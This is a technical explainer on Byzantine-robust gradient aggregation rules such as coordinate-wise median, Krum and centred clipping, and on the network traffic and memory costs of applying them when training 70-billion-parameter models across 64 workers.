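# The computational and communication cost of robust gradient aggregation for billion-parameter models

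## How large training runs combine gradients, and what a robust rule changes

Robust gradient aggregation is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results. A neural network consists mainly of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts these in small steps. At each step, a computer measures the model's error on a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. One machine is too slow for a large model, so engineers spread the examples over many machines and average their gradients. A robust method replaces the average with a function whose result cannot be changed much by a few arbitrary gradients.

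Much of the experimental work on robust aggregation rules uses small image classifiers. For instance, *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) compared five rules on two standard image datasets, with 16 and 25 workers. Yet *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) had noted that a model could already have 160 billion parameters. At that size, moving and storing the gradients is itself a problem, and the way large runs handle it leaves a robust rule with little of the information it needs.

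### Data-parallel training

In data-parallel training every worker has the same model and different data. Write n for the number of workers, d for the number of parameters and x₁, …, xₙ for the updates, the vectors that the workers contribute. An update is usually a gradient, though some systems let each worker take several steps alone and then send the total change. With θ for the parameters and γ for the step size, one step of training is

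$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\,F(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

F is the aggregation rule. In ordinary training it is the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$. All workers start from the same parameters and apply the same F, so their copies of the model stay identical.

Our running example is a model with d = 70 billion parameters, 16-bit gradients and n = 64 workers. At two bytes per parameter, each update is 140 GB. Using 16 bits is a convention, and some systems use more. According to *SS-HSDP* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), PyTorch's sharded trainer, FSDP2, can convert gradients to 32 bits before adding them. That would double the size of each update to 280 GB.

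Each worker in this example must be a group of GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), because one GPU doesn't have enough memory. For each parameter, mixed-precision training typically stores a 16-bit weight, a 32-bit copy of it, a 32-bit gradient and, with the popular Adam optimiser, two more 32-bit numbers. That comes to 18 bytes per parameter, or 1.26 TB in total, which is about 39 GB per GPU when spread over 32 GPUs. A cluster of 64 such workers has 2,048 GPUs, but n counts model replicas, not GPUs. The GPUs inside a worker combine their contributions before sending anything out, so one faulty GPU can spoil the worker's whole update.

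### The collective operations

Much of the theory assumes a central server that receives every update. Large runs mostly use collective operations instead, which are communication routines in which all workers take part. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (Weintraub, Banner and Orda, 2025) defines the three collective operations that ordinary training relies on.

If the parameter vector is split into 64 equal shards of about 1.09 billion parameters (2.19 GB) and each worker owns one, a reduce-scatter gives each owner the sum of all 64 workers' values for its shard. An all-gather sends what each worker holds to all the others. Running it after the reduce-scatter leaves every worker with the full summed vector, which is also the result of an all-reduce.

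These definitions specify only what each worker holds at the end, and implementations differ in how the data gets there. In the common ring implementation, each worker adds its numbers to a running sum and passes the sum to its neighbour, so no worker receives all the individual values needed to compute a median.

The fourth operation, all-to-all, keeps the workers' values separate. Each worker sends a different piece of its data to each other worker. If every worker sends its values for shard j to the owner of shard j, that owner holds 64 versions of the shard and can combine them using any rule. Weintraub and colleagues model their exchange this way because each shard owner must average whichever pieces arrive over an unreliable network.

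### Sharded training

Sharding also saves memory. With ZeRO (the Zero Redundancy Optimizer), each worker stores a shard of the training state instead of a full copy. Stage 1 shards the 32-bit weights and the optimiser state, stage 2 also shards the gradients, and stage 3 also shards the weights used in the forward and backward passes. FSDP (fully sharded data parallelism) is PyTorch's implementation of the same idea.

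Under stage 3, a worker all-gathers each layer's weights just before computing that layer. The backward pass, which produces the gradients, runs from the last layer to the first. As soon as it finishes a layer, a reduce-scatter sums that layer's gradients and sends each worker the piece it owns, while the GPUs compute the next layer. Xiang and colleagues note that this overlap can hide most of the communication time when computation is the bottleneck. If the 70 billion parameters were split into 80 equal layers, each reduce-scatter would process 1.75 GB per worker. The worker can reuse that memory after each reduce-scatter, so it never has to hold the full 140 GB update at once.

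Very large clusters often use a hybrid in which each small group of GPUs shards the model among its members, and other groups hold replicas of the same shards. In the running example, each worker is one such group. Its 32 GPUs gather weights and reduce-scatter gradients among themselves, and then each GPU all-reduces its slice of the gradient with its counterparts in the other 63 workers.

All of this machinery is designed to deliver sums of gradients, one layer at a time. Any robust rule that uses separate updates needs the network to deliver them individually, and a rule that compares whole vectors must also wait for the last layer before it can produce a result.

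### What one bad update can do

The mean has no defence at all. Suppose worker n wants the result to be some vector u, and sends

$$x_n = n\,u - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} x_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = u.$$

Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for every weighted sum with all weights nonzero. Giving the bad worker a weight of zero would help, but that requires knowing which worker is bad. The formula assumes that the attacker has seen the other updates. An attacker who has not seen them can still shift the mean by v by adding 64v to an otherwise honest update.

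An accidental fault can also corrupt the average. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of a number near 0.01 turns it into roughly 3 × 10³⁶, which is still enormous after dividing by 64. A fault like that is easy to spot, but Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few machines can also do significant damage by sending moderate values, which are hard to detect.

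The literature calls a worker whose update may be arbitrary a Byzantine worker, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The number of Byzantine workers is f, and their fraction f/n is ε. The name covers quite different causes:

- Someone may control a worker, or may have poisoned its training data.
- Someone may alter an honest worker's traffic on its way between sites. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, includes an attacker who controls only the communication. The recipient has no way to tell this from a dishonest worker, unless the messages carry some proof of origin.
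- Something may simply break. Yin and colleagues list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, add software bugs and biased local data.

Missing data is a much milder problem than wrong data, because random losses do not push the average in a particular direction the way a Byzantine worker can. Weintraub and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 64 accelerators and dropped 10% of the shard transmissions at random. Validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 10.65 to 10.78, and it reached 11.36 when 40% were dropped.

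### Rules that treat each coordinate separately

The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter k, the middle one of the n values:

$$[F]_k = \operatorname{median}\big([x_1]_k,\dots,[x_n]_k\big).$$

The trimmed mean sorts the same n values, discards the largest and smallest fraction β and averages the rest. With $U_k$ for the values that remain,

$$[F]_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{z\in U_k} z, \qquad \varepsilon \le \beta < \tfrac12 .$$

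To guard against f = 6 Byzantine workers out of 64, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the six largest and six smallest values for each parameter and averages the other 52. As long as f is less than half the number of workers, both this rule and the coordinate-wise median return a number within the range of the honest values for every parameter. The full output can be a vector that no worker sent, since its entries may come from different workers.

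### Rules that use distances between whole vectors

The other approach treats each update as a single point in d-dimensional space, and ‖·‖ stands for ordinary Euclidean length. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all updates:

$$F = \arg\min_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v-x_i\| .$$

The same formula with squared distances would give the mean. Because the distances are not squared, every update pulls on v with equal force, however far away it is.

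Krum outputs one of the updates it received. A naive version would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two Byzantine workers can defeat it. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all updates away, the other sends that average, and the rule picks it. Searching for the tightest cluster of n − f updates would be safer, but the number of candidate clusters explodes: about 75 million for n = 64 and f = 6. Krum is the compromise. It scores each update only against its nearest neighbours,

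$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N_i}\|x_i-x_j\|^2, \qquad F = x_{i^*},\quad i^*=\arg\min_i s(i),$$

where $N_i$ contains the n − f − 2 updates closest to $x_i$. With f = 6 that is 56 neighbours, and the rule needs the distances between all 2,016 pairs of workers.

Using one update out of 64 throws away most of the computation. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores:

$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in S_m} x_i .$$

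Blanchard and colleagues originally selected the m updates one at a time, running Krum again after each removal. They mentioned the simpler version, which computes the scores once, and left its proof open. It became the version in general use, and the proof arrived only with Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, for any n > 2f and m up to n − f. (They count neighbours slightly differently, taking n − f including the update itself.)

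Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, needs no comparison between pairs of workers. It starts from a reference point v, by default the previous step's output, and shortens every deviation from v to at most a radius τ before averaging:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\Big).$$

In the running example, no worker can shift the aggregate by more than τ/64 per pass, and one pass is often enough. The theorem for centred clipping covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, with no attempt made to tighten the constants. The experiments used 5 or 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, well above that limit, and centred clipping did best in almost all of them.

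Bulyan combines both approaches. It comes from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), by El Mhamdi and colleagues. A distance rule such as Krum runs repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter separately, Bulyan averages the n − 4f selected values nearest to their median:

$$[F]_k = \frac{1}{n-4f}\sum_{z\in M_k} z .$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of those values. Bulyan uses the second stage because the distance between whole vectors can be normal even when a single coordinate is badly wrong. This stage reduces the fraction of faulty workers Bulyan can tolerate, since it requires n ≥ 4f + 3.

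### How many Byzantine workers each rule tolerates

| Rule | What it compares | Condition | Largest f for n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | nothing | f = 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | single coordinates | n > 2f | 31 |
| Trimmed mean | single coordinates | n > 2f, β ≥ ε | 31 |
| Geometric median | whole vectors | n > 2f | 31 |
| Krum (original analysis) | whole vectors | n > 2f + 2 | 30 |
| Multi-Krum (2026 analysis) | whole vectors | n > 2f | 31 |
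| Centred clipping | whole vectors | ε ≤ 0.1 (proved) | 6 |
| Bulyan | both | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 15 |

The gap between 30 and 31 comes from the analysis and the exact definition. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) lists an adapted Krum among the rules that work for any f below n/2. No robust rule can tolerate a larger f, because when half the workers are Byzantine, there is no way to tell which half is honest.

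Tolerating 31 Byzantine workers is also a weaker promise than it sounds. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure robustness by a coefficient κ. For any set S of n − f workers who might be the honest ones, with mean $\bar x_S$, the rule must satisfy

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 .$$

The squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. They show that no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). For 64 workers, this lower bound is 0.12 at f = 6 but rises to 15.5 at f = 31, so the output may then lie far outside the cluster of honest updates.

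At f = 6, the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues put Krum's best possible κ between 1.15 and 6.5, and Multi-Krum's, with m = 58, between 0.46 and 2.5. The ranges overlap, so they don't establish which rule is better in the worst case, but they fit the preference for Multi-Krum that Bareilles and colleagues find among practitioners.

Some of these rules also introduce error when every worker is honest. Suppose an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. In their test on handwritten digits with very unequal class sizes and no attacker, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians plateaued at 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common classes. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit. Each worker in that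 test used one example at a time, which is close to the worst case. A worker in a large language-model run averages over many sequences, which should reduce the effect. However, Karimireddy and colleagues name language tasks as a typical source of the heavy-tailed gradients that cause it.

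## Why running sums cannot produce a median or a distance-based choice

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the running sums of a ring all-reduce with three workers and a model of three parameters, each of which is one shard. Worker 1 passes messages to worker 2, worker 2 to worker 3, and worker 3 to worker 1.

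On the first hop, worker 1 sends its first value, worker 2 its second and worker 3 its third. Each receiver adds its own value for the same parameter and passes the sum on.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own update | [5, 2, −10] | [8, −4, 7] | [9, 3, 8] |
| Hop 1: receives | 8 | 5 | −4 |
| Adds its own value | 8 − 10 = −2 (third parameter) | 5 + 8 = 13 (first) | −4 + 3 = −1 (second) |
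| Hop 2: receives | −1 | −2 | 13 |
| Adds its own value | −1 + 2 = 1 (second) | −2 + 7 = 5 (third) | 13 + 9 = 22 (first) |

That completes the reduce-scatter. The workers then pass the finished totals around in two more hops, without adding anything, and all three end up with [22, 1, 5]. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library for GPUs, works the same way, according to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025).

Suppose worker 1 holds −200 instead of −10. The running sum for the third parameter goes from 8 to −192 to −185, and the result is [22, 1, −185]. The coordinate-wise median is [8, 2, 7] in both cases, because worker 1's value is the lowest of the three either way. To find that median, worker 2 would need all three values, 8, −200 and 7, but it has only its own 7 and the sum −192.

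### What an operation needs to travel around a ring

The operation must be associative, meaning that (a ∘ b) ∘ c equals a ∘ (b ∘ c), so that workers can combine the values piece by piece. In a ring, the order of the values must not matter either, since each shard starts at a different worker. The running state, which each worker passes on, must also stay as small as one shard. In the running example, a message is 2.19 GB whether it holds the sum of two workers' values or of 63.

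Standard software builds in both requirements. The MPI Forum's *User-Defined Reduction Operations*, part of a widely used standard for parallel computing, lets programmers supply their own operation for an all-reduce. It assumes that the operation is associative, and the output must have as many elements as each input. Associativity also lets workers combine values along a tree, which is faster, but a tree passes on partial results just as a ring does. NVIDIA's NCCL is more restrictive. Its listed operations are sum, product, minimum, maximum and average, and the custom operator in *User Defined Reduction Operators* only multiplies each worker's values by a number before summing them.

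The condition needs the size limit as well as associativity. Joining lists is associative, so a ring could pass along a growing list of every individual value and apply any rule at the end, but the last message would hold 63 versions of a shard, or 138 GB. *Data Cube* (Gray, Bosworth and colleagues, 1996) makes the same distinction for databases. It calls a function holistic if no fixed amount of storage can summarise part of its input, and gives the median as an example.

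| Quantity, for 64 workers | Running state per parameter | Fits in one shard? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | one number | yes |
| Maximum | one number | yes |
| Count of values below a threshold | one integer | yes |
| Sign vote (+1 or −1 from each worker) | one integer | yes |
| Trimmed mean, f = 6 | 13 numbers | no |
| Median | up to 32 numbers | no |

A trimmed mean can be computed in a running pass, but it needs larger messages than a sum does. For each coordinate, a message would have to contain the six smallest values so far, the six largest and the sum of the rest, which makes it 13 times as large as a shard.

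An operation can run in the ring without being robust. For example, a single worker can make the maximum arbitrarily large. A sign vote limits each worker's influence, and in the example it gives the same totals, [3, 1, 1], for −10 and −200, but it returns only a direction for each parameter.

Could each worker transform its own update in some clever way, so that a plain average of the results is robust? Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, prove that this is impossible if the transformation g depends on nothing except the update. They require the error to be proportional to the spread of the honest updates, so when the honest workers all send the same vector a, the rule must return exactly a. If the last worker sends y, this means

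$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,g(a)+\frac{1}{n}\,g(y)=a \quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } y.$$

Setting y = a gives g(a) = a for every a. The left side is then the ordinary mean, which differs from a whenever y ≠ a. This result does not apply to centred clipping, which also uses a reference point and a radius from outside the current updates. But workers can't be relied on to clip their own updates, because a Byzantine worker has no reason to shorten its own.

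### Why the median does not fit

Passing a running median from worker to worker can give the wrong result, and the result can depend on which worker starts. For the third parameter, the correct median is 7. If worker 3 starts, it sends 8, worker 1 takes the median of 8 and −200, which is −96, and worker 2 takes the median of −96 and 7, which is −44.5. If worker 2 starts instead, the result is −96.25.

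Taking medians of larger groups doesn't solve the problem. Suppose nine workers form three groups with the values {1, 100, 100}, {2, 100, 100} and {3, 4, 5}. The group medians are 100, 100 and 4, so the median of the medians is 100, while the median of all nine values is 5. If the four values of 100 came from Byzantine workers, the median of all nine is still within the honest range, but the median of medians is the value the Byzantine workers sent.

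A more elaborate summary cannot work in a single trip around the ring either. *Lower Bounding the Space Complexity of One-Pass Algorithms* (Gidney, 2014) gives a short argument that applies directly to a ring. Suppose the first four of seven workers hold 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the fourth is about to send its message.

- If the other three workers all hold huge positive numbers, the median is 7.
- If one of the three holds a huge negative number instead, the median is 5.
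- With two huge negative numbers it is 3, and with three it is 2.

The fourth worker doesn't know which of the four values so far will be the median, so its message must contain all of them, though it doesn't have to preserve their order. With 64 workers, and the lower of the two middle values taken as the median, the message halfway round the ring must contain 32 values for every parameter. Without compression, that is 70 GB, half of a full update. After the halfway point, the message can shrink as more values are ruled out as the median.

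Munro and Paterson (1980) showed in *Selection and Sorting with Limited Storage* that an algorithm that reads the data once and can only compare values needs exactly K + 1 memory locations to find the Kth highest of N values, for any K up to half of N. Finding the 32nd highest of 64 values therefore takes 33 locations, 32 for the candidates and one for the value just read. Most later research has pursued approximate medians, as Cormode and Veselý (2019) note in *A Tight Lower Bound for Comparison-Based Quantile Summaries*. These need much less memory when the input is very long, but they save little with only 64 values per parameter.

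Repeated passes over the data reduce the memory needed. Munro and Paterson show that an algorithm that finds the median in P passes needs at least on the order of $N^{1/P}$ memory locations. For 16-bit numbers, simple counts are enough to find the exact median. On each pass, the workers count how many of them hold a value below some threshold, and the shard owner uses the total to halve the range in which the median can lie. After 16 passes, only one value remains. Running sums can therefore produce a median, but only with 16 rounds of communication instead of one.

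### Why Krum and Multi-Krum do not fit

The distances that Krum needs cannot be recovered from a sum. In the three-worker example with −200, the squared distance between workers 2 and 3 is 51, while the squared distance from worker 1 to each of them is more than 42,000. Any distance-based rule would single out worker 1. But if all three workers had sent the same vector, one third of [22, 1, −185], the ring would have delivered the same sum, and every distance would be zero.

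A worker that keeps a running selection instead of a running sum, choosing the best updates so far and choosing again when the next one arrives, doesn't reproduce Multi-Krum. Gillespie (2026) proves this in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* with a single counterexample that uses six random vectors of 200 numbers each and f = 1. Gillespie's version of Multi-Krum keeps n − f − 2 updates, so it selects three of the six vectors (1, 3 and 5) when applied to all of them, and two when applied to the first five. Adding the sixth vector to those two gives a different set of three.

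The counterexample is small because for larger n the running selection does not even have the right size. With three vectors left and f = 1, the formula gives zero vectors to keep, and Gillespie's convention in that case is to keep them all. In the running example with f = 6, Multi-Krum would keep 56 of the 64 updates, but choosing from the first 63 leaves 55, and choosing again after the last one arrives leaves 48.

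Gillespie's lemma rules out only this natural way of carrying a selection forward. Gidney's method gives a more general result for Krum. Suppose eight of the 64 workers have contributed, again with f = 6, and the other 56 updates all lie the same tiny distance from one of those eight, in mutually perpendicular directions. Krum scores each update by its distances to its 56 nearest neighbours, so the central update has the lowest score and Krum returns it. If no worker had sent that update, Krum would have to return something else. The message after eight workers must therefore contain enough information to determine, for every possible vector, whether it was among the eight. That amounts to carrying eight complete updates, or 1.12 TB.

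Choosing whole updates causes a second difficulty, which the mean doesn't have. Gillespie's companion lemma covers the case where two updates have almost equal scores, so that an arbitrarily small error can change which one Multi-Krum selects. However small the error, the output then moves by Δ/m, where Δ is the distance between the two updates and m is the number selected. If m = 5 and the two updates differ by 1 in a single parameter, that parameter changes by 0.2.

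Such errors are routine because computers round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the terms. When Gillespie added the squared differences for 45 pairs of vectors in two orders, 39 of the totals differed. Changes of selection seem to be much rarer. In 1,600 test cases, some built to be close to a tie, rounding the vectors to a fixed grid never changed the selection. Those vectors had only 200 entries, so the tests are weak evidence of how often near-ties would occur with 70 billion.

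If 64 shard owners each calculated the scores separately, two of them could select different sets of workers, and the combined result would not match any single Multi-Krum selection. Gillespie avoids this by using integer arithmetic, which gives the same answer regardless of the order of operations, and a fixed tie-breaking rule. Calculating the scores once and sending every shard owner the same selection would also work.

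### A sum does not show who contributed what

A running sum also removes the information needed to identify a faulty worker. When worker 2 receives −192, it can detect that something unusual happened upstream, but it can't determine which worker was responsible, because −200 from worker 1 and 8 from worker 3 add up to the same value as −96 from each. After the final hops, every worker has the total of −185, which contains even less information about its source.

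In a 64-worker ring, each worker receives 63 messages during the reduce-scatter. The first contains one neighbour's values, the second contains a sum over two workers, and the last contains a sum over 63. Each message concerns a different shard, so the worker can't subtract one from another to isolate a single worker's contribution. Even when a total is obviously wrong, as after a bit flip, it doesn't show which of the 64 workers to replace.

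If a worker's neighbours kept records, they could reconstruct its contribution by subtracting what it received from what it passed on, though rounding would make the result approximate. Checking every worker this way would also require comparing messages the size of the original shards, which would bring back the communication that summing was meant to avoid.

The missing evidence matters even for operations that fit in a ring. Fang and colleagues assume that an attacker changes its gradient beforehand and then relays messages faithfully, and they suggest a separate integrity check to enforce this. The assumption makes little difference for an ordinary sum during the reduce-scatter, because altering the running total has the same effect as sending a different update. But it is essential for a sign vote, because any odd total from −63 to 63 is possible after 63 workers. A dishonest relay could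 replace 63 with −63, and the next worker could not detect the change.

### Workers can still share the work

Fang and colleagues conclude that robust rules designed for a central server do not apply to ring-based systems. This is true of rings that pass running sums, but it does not mean that one machine must collect every full update. Gillespie argues that robust rules need only an agreed set of updates, with no coordinator, although every participant in that design holds the whole set.

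Workers can also shard the work under these rules if they replace the reduce-scatter with an all-to-all exchange. For the third parameter, worker 2 then receives −200 and 8 as separate numbers and takes the median of these and its own 7, which is 7. Worker 3 does the same for the first parameter and gets 8, and worker 1 gets 2 for the second. An all-gather then gives everyone [8, 2, 7], and no worker has to hold another worker's complete update.

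The distance calculation can also be split among the shard owners, because a squared distance is a sum over parameters. For workers 1 and 2, the owners of the three parameters calculate 9, 36 and 42,849, which add up to the full squared distance of 42,894. Once the shard owners have received the individual values, even a ring can add up these partial distances.

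## The traffic needed to compare individual updates

Let B = 2d be the size of one update in bytes, which is 140 GB in the running example. Traffic inside a worker is the same for every aggregation rule, so the comparison can omit it.

### Four ways to combine 64 updates

In a ring all-reduce, each worker sends a message of B/n bytes on each of the n − 1 hops of the reduce-scatter, and again on each of the n − 1 hops of the all-gather:

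$$2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,B = 2\times\frac{63}{64}\times 140\ \text{GB}\approx 276\ \text{GB}.$$

It receives the same amount. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula, which also appears in *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026). The factor in front of B approaches 2 but never reaches it, so a worker in a ring of 640 would send barely more than a worker in a ring of 64.

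With a central server, each worker sends 140 GB and receives 140 GB. The server receives nB, which is 8.96 TB, and sends the same amount. The total traffic is 17.9 TB, only slightly more than the ring's 17.6 TB, but all of it enters or leaves a single machine.

An all-gather of the full updates, which Avesani and colleagues call the naive all-reduce, removes the need for a server. Every worker receives the other 63 updates, (n − 1)B or 8.82 TB, and applies the rule itself, so no worker has to trust another to apply it correctly. Each participant in Gillespie's design receives the same amount. The all-gather moves 564 TB in total, n/2 = 32 times as much as the ring all-reduce.

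The fourth route splits the server's work among the shard owners, using an all-to-all and then an all-gather. Each worker sends (n − 1)B/n in each of the two exchanges, which again comes to 276 GB.

| Route | Each worker sends | Each worker receives | Busiest machine receives | Total sent | Who sees individual values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce | 2(n − 1)B/n = 276 GB | 276 GB | 276 GB | 17.6 TB | nobody |
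| Central server | B = 140 GB | 140 GB | nB = 8.96 TB | 17.9 TB | the server |
| Full all-gather | (n − 1)B = 8.82 TB | 8.82 TB | 8.82 TB | 564 TB | every worker |
| All-to-all, then all-gather | 2(n − 1)B/n = 276 GB | 276 GB | 276 GB | 17.6 TB | each owner, for its shard |

These transfer times depend on the network. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the bandwidth between the nodes of a cluster (servers with several GPUs each) at tens of gigabytes per second. If each GPU had its own 50 GB/s connection, a worker could send 1.6 TB/s. At full speed, the ring's 276 GB would take 0.17 seconds and the full all-gather 5.5 seconds, on every training step. A server with the same connection as a worker would need 5.6 seconds just to receive the updates. Over a home connection of 300 Mb/s, even the ring would take two hours, and the full all-gather 65 hours.

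### The all-to-all route step by step

Suppose the rule is the coordinate-wise median, and worker 7 owns shard 7.

1. Worker 7 divides its update into 64 pieces of 2.19 GB, one per shard.
2. It keeps its piece for shard 7 and sends each of the other 63 to the worker that owns that shard. This takes 137.8 GB.
3. The other 63 workers send it their pieces for shard 7, also 137.8 GB. Worker 7 now has 64 separate values for each of 1.09 billion parameters, and it knows which worker sent each one.
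4. It takes the median of the 64 values for each parameter, which leaves 2.19 GB of results.
5. It sends these results to the other 63 workers, which takes another 137.8 GB, and receives their finished shards.

The updates can be arranged as a table with a row for each worker and a column for each shard. Worker 7 starts with row 7 and holds column 7 after the third step. The row and the column are each 140 GB, but an owner that waits for the whole column also needs enough memory to hold it.

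By this measure, a ring that adds values along the way generates as much traffic as an all-to-all that delivers them individually. For each shard, the ring passes 63 messages of 2.19 GB from neighbour to neighbour, while the all-to-all sends 63 messages of the same size straight to the shard's owner. No route can deliver the individual values uncompressed with less traffic, because the owner must receive 63 values from other workers for every parameter. Finding the median in a ring by 16 rounds of counting would require more traffic. With one byte per count and a one-bit answer per parameter, each worker would send about 1.2 TB.

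The exchange can also run layer by layer, with each worker owning one 64th of every layer. A coordinate-wise rule can then overlap with the backward pass, just as an ordinary reduce-scatter does. However, with 80 equal layers, each GPU sends only about 0.85 MB per layer to each of its 63 counterparts, so the fixed delay in starting each transfer matters more. A distance-based rule has to wait for the last layer, after which the owners must add up their partial distances. For 2,016 pairs of workers, these distances take up only about 8 KB per owner.

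### Large runs already replace the ring with an all-to-all

Several training systems use the first half of this route for reasons unrelated to robustness. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one in a large production run. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. DeepSeek's engineers rounded the experts' gradients to 16 bits to halve their traffic. A ring or tree would have accumulated errors by adding these gradients in low precision at each step, so the engineers used an all-to-all to deliver them separately and had each receiving GPU add them in 32-bit arithmetic.

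At that point each receiving GPU holds the individual values for its part of the gradient, so replacing the sum with a median would require no further communication. Sending the values separately may reduce traffic, because workers can send them in 16 bits, whereas some systems add them in 32 bits. In the running example, a 32-bit reduce-scatter sends 276 GB per worker, and a 16-bit all-to-all sends 138 GB.

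Compression gives a stronger reason to abandon the ring. Workers can't add compressed numbers directly, so in a ring they would have to decompress, add and compress again at every hop. *Echo* (2026) uses an all-to-all for this reason in a 4-bit scheme for splitting a model's layers across GPUs. *ZeRO++* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023), an early Microsoft system of this kind for gradients, reduced them from 16 bits to 4, sent them in an all-to-all, restored their precision and then added them. This cut the number of successive compression steps from one per GPU to one in total.

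Their first version had a serious flaw. In a ring, each node sends roughly one update's worth of data to the next node, however many GPUs it contains. In a direct all-to-all, every GPU sends its own data to the other nodes. With N GPUs per node and gradients compressed by a factor Z, a node sends

$$\frac{N}{Z}\,B \quad\text{instead of}\quad B .$$

With Z = 4 and the 16-GPU nodes that Wang and colleagues used in their tests, the compressed version would have sent four times as much data between nodes as the uncompressed ring. They avoided this by adding the gradients inside each node first, which cut the traffic between nodes to B/4.

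On 384 GPUs, ZeRO++ trained models of 18 to 138 billion parameters 1.79 to 2.16 times as fast as ordinary ZeRO when each node had a single 100 Gb/s connection, and 1.13 to 1.30 times as fast when each node had eight. These speedups come from the gradient exchange together with two techniques that reduce the traffic for weights. In a separate test on 128 GPUs, each of the three techniques alone gave a speedup of about 1.3 to 1.4 on the slow network and 1.13 to 1.16 on the fast one. The gradient exchange saves time by compressing gradients and adding them inside each node, so a rule that compares uncompressed updates from every GPU would not get its speedup.

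Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ZipCCL*, tested an exchange closer to what a robust rule needs, because their compression loses no information. It shortens the most common exponents in 16-bit numbers and brings the average down to about 11 bits. Their library measures the network at the start and then chooses between an all-to-all and the native reduce-scatter. For b bytes of data, it estimates the times as

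$$T_{\text{native}}=\alpha_{\text{native}}+\beta_{\text{native}}\,b,\qquad T_{\text{all-to-all}}=\alpha_{\text{all-to-all}}+\beta_{\text{all-to-all}}\,e\,s\,b .$$

Here α is the startup time, β is the time per byte, and e is the compressed size of the data as a fraction of its original size. The factor s is 0.5 if the native operation uses 32-bit numbers and the all-to-all uses 16-bit ones. If startup times are negligible, the all-to-all is faster when its time per byte is less than 1/(es) times that of the native operation. With e = 11/16 and s = 0.5, it breaks even at 2.9 times the native time per byte. An uncompressed robust exchange has e = 1, so it breaks even at twice the time per byte of a 32-bit reduce-scatter, but only at the same time per byte as a 16-bit one.

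On the main test cluster, with 64 GPUs and a 200 Gb/s network, the native reduce-scatter was faster. The library's best communication speedup, 1.35, is for all-gather. Lin and colleagues also report that the automatic choice gave an average speedup of 1.39 in five of seven hardware layouts and no change in the other two, compared with a version of the library that lacked the choice. If that version always used the all-to-all, the native operation must have been faster in those five layouts, as it was on the main cluster. An uncompressed all-to-all would avoid the compression work but carry 45% more data, so it would probably have been slower than the native operation there too.

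The delay added by the exchange also depends on how much computation is available to hide it. Xiang and colleagues built a version of their trainer that moves gradients directly between GPUs and adds them on arrival, without occupying the GPUs' arithmetic units during the transfer. It was 33.5% slower than their version with conventional communication at the smallest workload per GPU, and 8.8% faster at the largest. Conventional communication took up 10–20% of the arithmetic units and slowed one of the matrix multiplications running alongside it by 51%. The comparison covers the transfer of weights as well as gradients, so it doesn't isolate the all-to-all, but it suggests that the extra delay is easiest to hide when runs do a lot of computation between exchanges.

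### Equal volume does not mean equal time

Counting the bytes each worker sends doesn't account for how far they travel. On a network wired as a one-way ring, a message to a worker 40 places away occupies 40 links. The all-to-all would put 4.41 TB on every link, which is n/2 = 32 times the 138 GB for a reduce-scatter. *SHORTCUT* (2025) shows this effect for recursive doubling, a different algorithm in which GPUs exchange data with increasingly distant partners. The usual cost model gives recursive doubling the same bandwidth cost as a ring all-reduce, but in a simulation of 16 GPUs wired as a ring, the ring all-reduce was faster at every message size from 1 KB to 1 GB.

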